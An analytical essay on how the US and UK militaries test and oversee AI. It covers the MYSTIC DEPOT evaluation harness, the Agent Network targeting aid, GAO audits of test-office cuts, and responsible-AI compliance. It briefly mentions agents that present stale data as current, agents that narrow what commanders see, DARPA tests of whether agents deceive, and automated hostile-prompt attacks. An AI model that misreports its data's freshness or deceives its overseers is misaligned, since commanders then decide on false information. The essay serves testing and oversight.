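In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness that could do some of this testing. A harness is software that gives different AI systems the same tasks, records what they do and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) described the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT. The agencies wanted a harness that would work with any company's system, on secret networks and on computers with no outside connection. They also wanted benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. Companies had 13 days to respond, until 24 March.

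The most ambitious requirement in the request, which is quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), is that evaluators find out whether human-AI teams achieve better results "than either humans or AI alone". If officers succeed in 70 per cent of scenarios, the AI in 80 and the team in 76, the team has done better than the officers but worse than the AI alone.

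Testers would need about 1,700 independent scenarios in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 76 and 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The harness can run the AI-only group overnight, but the team would need 1,700 hours at an hour per scenario. Testers could detect a difference between 70 and 85 per cent with about 120 scenarios per group, so the harness is more likely to help them detect large differences than small ones.

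The agencies also asked for controlled simulation of weak or broken network links. An agent that loses its connection partway through a task may continue with old data and present the result as current. Testers could cut the link at each of 50 steps in turn and repeat each case 20 times. Few organisations would do these 1,000 runs by hand, but an automated test harness could reasonably do them.

The harness would also be required to run automated attacks, sending hostile prompts and other known patterns of attack to each new model. This is a good way to check that an old weakness has not returned after an update. Automated attacks are less likely to produce an improvised trick, such as a Marine hiding under a cardboard box, so human attackers would still be necessary.

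The request was for something that researchers had recently considered unfinished. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, published by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center in September 2024, concluded that a harness for generative AI needed more research on measures and datasets, and on how to balance results when tasks have competing objectives. Asking companies to propose solutions may speed up that research, but a working harness could still produce precise scores for the wrong things. Public reporting does not make clear whether the agencies have chosen a supplier.

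### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, announced the kind of system that MYSTIC DEPOT might test. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with three regional commands, and the project builds on technology from Palantir and Lumbra.

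The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Its announcement does not name the testers or give a schedule, a pass mark or any results, so outsiders cannot judge whether the department keeps its promise. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

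According to the department, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the agents influence those decisions by choosing what commanders see. If they reduce a thousand reports to three options, a commander can reject all three but may never learn of a fourth. Testers could give the same reports to experienced analysts, have them agree on the best option, and count how often the agents leave it out. They should also plant false reports and count how often commanders approve options based on them.

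The project's breadth makes it harder to approve. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A slow, occasionally inconsistent agent might be useful for planning a campaign over several weeks but dangerous in the minutes before a strike. Approving agents separately for each role would fit the evidence better than approving the whole network at once.

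### Common benchmarks or mission tests?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes standard military benchmarks and a central repository for them, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Officials could use the benchmarks to compare competing models, and companies would have to take part in the tests before the Pentagon awarded a contract. The memo suggests adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, and building on a pilot project that the Pentagon began with Scale AI in February 2024.

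There is a strong case for a common benchmark when every supplier would otherwise choose its own test. Shared tasks also let officials see whether a new version is worse than the last. The memo uses Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a general exam for language models, as one of its templates and would adapt it to military tasks.

The objection is that a high average on a fixed exam may be a poor guide to performance on a particular mission. Suppose model A scores 90 per cent on questions about doctrine and 60 on checking orders for conflicts, while model B scores 80 on both. If four-fifths of the exam concerns doctrine, A averages 84 and B averages 80. For a headquarters whose work is four-fifths checking orders, the weighted averages would be 66 for A and 80 for B. Publishing the two scores separately would solve this problem, but would not help with a task that the exam omits.

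The memo largely accepts this objection. It recommends benchmarks for particular regions and uses, with measures such as delay, resistance to manipulation and performance under stress. This would make the tests more relevant but the scores harder to compare, and the memo does not fully resolve that conflict.

DARPA has sought to test agents in a simulated market, where researchers can observe whether they adapt, collaborate or deceive. The other participants react, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising answers. But two agents may face different situations in the same market, which makes them harder to compare fairly. Agents may also behave differently in a military headquarters than in a market.

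A sensible compromise is to standardise the harness and let each command supply its own mission scenarios. Every supplier would face the same recording, scoring and network failures, and a small common set of scenarios would still allow comparisons between commands. Testers would need to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, for the same reason they withhold an independent test set of images. MYSTIC DEPOT's request for "gaming resistance" indicates that the agencies expect suppliers to tune their systems to the test.

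## Audits of how testing is carried out

Rules about withheld images and secret test scenarios are useful only if someone has the time and authority to enforce them. In the United States, the main outside check on enforcement is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In June 2026, GAO published an audit of the operational test office, and in October it published one on how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI.

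### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering the operational test office to reduce its staff and stop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require. He expected to save $300 million a year and argued that such work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them occupied, and the memorandum left it with 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the posts down by area:

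| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had regained 15 posts by January 2026, which brought it to 45, according to GAO's table. The cyber team was nearly back to its old size, but the team for land weapons had 5 posts instead of 19. The table's rows for May 2025 add up to only 89 posts, leaving another 37 unaccounted for. Some of those may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of these directorates handled emerging technologies.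 It also dates the recovery to 45 posts to September 2025 rather than January 2026.

Action officers, the officials who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, which matters for machine learning because jammers and radios that adapt in real time are among the hardest learned systems to test.

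The memorandum also ended contractor support within seven days. The contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and action officers could not access it for about two months. Officials who have only a programme's summary cannot recalculate its error rates or find out how many of its trials were independent.

The office lost influence as well as staff. Its deputy directors had belonged to the senior executive service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the armed services. Rank matters because a deputy director may have to tell a general that a favoured weapon needs months more testing. Hegseth's reorganisation abolished the deputies' posts, and the office added their duties to the existing work of lower-ranking action officers. The director told GAO about efforts to upgrade the new posts.

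### The oversight list and rapid acquisition

From fiscal 2021 to 2024, the office's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes. It then fell 35 per cent in one year, from 265 to 173. GAO's table shows that 173 is the number after the removals, although Breaking Defense gave it as the number before them.

Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Published accounts do not give the number in each group, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop was due to the staff cuts. Removing an active programme because nobody is free to supervise it reduces oversight, unlike removing one that has finished its tests.

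Although the list is shorter, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026. These averages are a crude measure of workload, because the posts include administrators but not military staff, and programmes vary greatly in size.

After a programme leaves the list, its service can still run an operational test, but the independent office no longer reviews the plan or writes its own assessment. This leaves the evaluation to the service that wants the weapon.

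GAO was particularly concerned about the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined route for prototyping and fielding weapons quickly. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. GAO reported that action officers feared the services might choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but it did not claim that any service had done so. One of its questions for Congress was whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these efforts.

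### A risk without a confirmed case

GAO concluded that the cuts make it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls will reach troops, but it did not confirm any case of this. Its auditors examined staffing records and documents and interviewed officials, but did not list reanalysing tests of individual weapons among their methods. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the office can do less, but it provides little evidence of whether weapons have become worse.

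Some of the evidence also comes from action officers, who have good reason to say that their office needs more staff but are also best placed to notice what they no longer have time to check. The staffing figures and the two-month loss of data do not depend on their opinion.

The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because only a year had passed. A weapon whose test plan got a hurried review in 2025 might not reach troops for several years, and a rare fault would take even longer to appear. GAO could get better evidence by randomly selecting active programmes that left the list and asking independent analysts to reassess their test data. Any serious faults they found that the services had not recorded would be confirmed cases. The argument for restoring the posts would be weaker if the analysts found none in a reasonably large sample.

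The Pentagon has not published its own assessment of how the reorganisation affected testing. Congress asked the office to report on this within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

### Withdrawal of the public test reports

On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after a background check. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

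The explanation is plausible in principle. One report might mention that a radar works poorly in heavy rain, another that a ship relies on that radar, and a third that the radar's replacement is two years late. Each fact is of limited use alone, but together they suggest when to attack the ship. A language model can search thousands of pages for such combinations far faster than an analyst.

The argument is much stronger for future reports than for old ones. Any serious adversary could have copied the old reports during the previous 25 years, so the restriction mainly affects people who hadn't already done so. They can still find many of the documents, because the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived the annual reports and oversight lists (POGO, 2026).

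Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, objected in a letter to Hegseth on 12 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They argued that public reports put pressure on the Pentagon to fix faults before someone is hurt. They also cited the statute that governs the office. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the statute requires the director to give Congress, at the same time, an unclassified version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls".

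The passage the critics quote requires the office to submit to Congress a version that needs no controls on its distribution. The passage does not mention a website, but there is no obvious reason to require an access card to read such a document, so the critics have the stronger argument about the law's purpose. Military Times goes further and describes online publication as a legal obligation.

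Officials have limited these reports before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they briefly removed the reports from the website but still gave printed copies to news organisations. In December 2021, under a different administration, Breaking Defense reported that the office planned to restrict some of its information on weapons.

Warren and Norcross asked for answers by 26 August, but by late October there was no news that the reports had returned to the public website. The public had learned from one of the office's annual reports that officials accredited the F-35's simulator with 65 deficiencies outstanding. Earlier in 2026, defence officials had also blocked the release of GAO's yearly review of the F-35, so outsiders lost two sources on the aircraft within months.

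### The October review of AI projects

A 2021 Pentagon memorandum sets out six "tenets" of responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and the monitoring of systems in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the October review, told NPR that the department expects its components to follow the tenets but that they do not have the force of a formal instruction.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February. GAO surveyed ten components, such as military services and defence agencies, about ten selected projects. Some recognised targets, and others processed surveillance data or supported tactical decisions. Most of the components reported taking at least initial steps to apply the responsible AI tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

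NPR's account of the review, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives three less favorable results. The last column of the table below shows how uncertain each result would be if the ten projects were a random sample.

| Officials' answers | Number out of 10 | 95% range for all projects, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26–88% |
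| Said requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| Did not know whether continuous monitoring would follow fielding | 3 | 7–65% |

The six officials who had identified operational risks may well have been running the better projects, because every military system carries some risk and a team has to look for risks before it can report any. The other four officials' projects may have been safe or at an early stage, or their teams may not have looked for risks.

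The answers about monitoring are more worrying. The operational test office's manual requires each programme's test strategy to include a monitoring plan, so an official who does not know whether monitoring will happen either has no plan yet or does not know what it says. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which could partly explain these answers. The three systems with "don't know" answers may still be monitored well.

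### What a sample of ten can support

Ten projects are too few to give a precise estimate for all 378. Even with random selection, three answers out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 25 to about 246 of the 378 projects. The problem is the number of projects sampled, not that they make up less than 3 per cent of the total, since a random sample of 1,000 people can describe a country of 300 million fairly well.

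GAO selected its ten projects rather than drawing them at random, so even those wide ranges do not strictly apply. If it favoured prominent projects, they may have had more staff and closer supervision than the rest, which would make the problems more common elsewhere. If it favoured difficult ones, such as target recognition, the problems might be less common elsewhere. Statistical methods cannot correct for this unless the effect of the selection on the answers is known.

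The review does support narrower conclusions. At least three officials working on military AI could not say whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously, and at least four acknowledged a mismatch between their requirements and the department's principles. One example is enough to refute a claim that every project follows those principles, and the officials had little reason to make their own work look worse than it was.

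The survey is weaker evidence that a problem is absent. If one project in ten had a serious defect, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To estimate a proportion among 378 projects to within about 10 percentage points, GAO would need a random sample of about 77. GAO could also make such a survey more useful by asking for each project's monitoring plan as well as the official's answer, because an official may mistakenly believe that a plan exists.

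The findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. Of the 64 efforts the Pentagon had listed to put responsible AI into practice, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their parent office was restructuring. The council in which components discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

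GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October. That was eight days after publication, so the delay shows very little about whether the Pentagon will follow through.

### Guidance for programmes that buy AI

Some programmes fall short because officials have not given them clear enough guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, although parts of the department were already using it. Some of the 13 private companies GAO interviewed about their own practice stressed the need to negotiate intellectual property and data rights in the contract. Those terms can affect whether a contractor gives testers the training data years later.

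The DoD Office of Inspector General similarly warned that the responsibilities of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office were unclear to the people who had to work with it, because the Pentagon's AI policy was unfinished. In February 2022 the deputy secretary had ordered officials to develop the policy, but the directive and instruction that would contain it were still drafts in June 2024.

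Programmes have had more guidance since the department issued its manual and guidebook on testing AI. A manager buying an image classifier now has a usable procedure and must choose the thresholds. The manual does not cover language-model agents, so a manager buying one must also devise much of the procedure.

Contracts also have to reflect the guidance. In a later review of federal AI purchases, GAO listed monitoring performance and obtaining data rights among the long-standing difficulties, and noted a concern that models may degrade over time.

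### The case for faster and lighter testing

Hegseth argued for speed most directly in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, for instance because the system needs expensive repairs. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack what they need. In a January 2026 speech, he applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that moving too slowly would do more harm than imperfect systems would.

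Skipping a trial is better when the delay would be expected to do more harm than a possible fault. Suppose a new jammer would stop ten drone attacks a month if it works, but has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault. A six-month trial would find the fault, but troops would go without the jammer in the meantime. Fielding it immediately would stop 48 more attacks on average (0.8 × 10 × 6). The expected harm is 0.2 × H, where H is the harm the fault would do, measured in attacks. Skipping the trial is therefore better if H is less than 240.

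If the trial took two weeks instead of six months, fielding the jammer immediately would stop only four extra attacks on average, and skipping the trial would be a mistake for any fault worse than 20. Speed is therefore a strong argument against long trials but a much weaker one against short trials.

The calculation also needs the chance of a fault, which officials mostly estimate from tests. Without tests, a manager who believes the chance is 5 per cent and a tester who believes it is 40 per cent have no good way to settle their disagreement. Acquisition risk can also become operational risk, because a fault that nobody finds before purchase will still be there when troops use the system in war. If the weapon picks its own targets, the fault may cause it to harm the wrong people.

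Critics of the old system have a good case that it was slow and rigid. The Defense Science Board objected to testing tied to procurement milestones, and Jack Shanahan doubted that central facilities could keep up with wartime updates. GAO partly agreed, and in December 2025 it recommended that the Pentagon's policies require early involvement of testers, repeated testing with tools such as digital twins, and continuing input from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.

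Those reforms would speed up testing by starting it earlier and spreading it out, which requires more of testers' time at the start of a programme. An office with 45 civilian posts is poorly equipped to provide that time. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The office has also rebuilt its cyber team and created a combined area for space and strategic weapons. The main disagreement is over whether a smaller office can supervise faster tests or will just supervise fewer of them.

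CNAS has proposed scaling the amount of testing to the risk of the system. A programme needs 29 trials without a failure to claim 90 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, and 299 to claim 99 per cent. For a drone that only points a camera, with an analyst checking every alarm, 90 per cent may be good enough, in which case testing it to 99 per cent would add 270 unnecessary trials. A drone that fires on its own detections should meet a much higher standard.

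Scaling tests to risk is sensible, but someone has to decide how risky each system is. A programme manager who is behind schedule has an incentive to call a system low-risk, and a system's uses can change after approval. For example, an analyst who checked every alarm may later be replaced by software that passes the alarms to a gun crew. The proposal works best when someone outside the programme can challenge the risk classification and reopen it after such a change. In the United States, the operational test office is the natural candidate for this role, so cutting its staff makes it harder to lighten testing safely.

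Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputes that responsible practice conflicts with speed. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as "operationally effective AI", since troops learn from good testing what a system can and cannot do. GAO similarly argues that troops will adopt a system more quickly if they have reason to trust it. This is plausible, and a programme could check it by comparing how often units use well-tested and lightly tested versions of similar tools.

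### British rules and the evidence of compliance

The UK Ministry of Defence published its rules for AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*. They cover the governance, development and assurance of AI throughout a system's life. The directive part is binding policy within the ministry, which makes it formally stronger than the American tenets, but it is not an act of Parliament and the ministry can revise it.

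The British rules also make named people responsible for applying them. Parts of the ministry have Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisations use the technology. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained in May 2025 that the Pentagon has plenty of principles but too little clarity about who is responsible for what, which is the problem these British posts address.

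In October 2025 these officers jointly reported their progress in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Publishing it is to the ministry's credit, because it gives Parliament and the public something to question. But the officers who wrote it are also responsible for applying the policy, so it is closer to a company's annual report than to an audit. GAO's October review also relied on officials' accounts of their own projects, but an outside body chose the projects and the questions.

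Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office, could do the same. It might draw a random sample of the ministry's AI projects, ask for the test records that the policy requires, and publish how many projects could produce them. That count would not reveal any military secrets and would be better evidence of compliance than either country has published.
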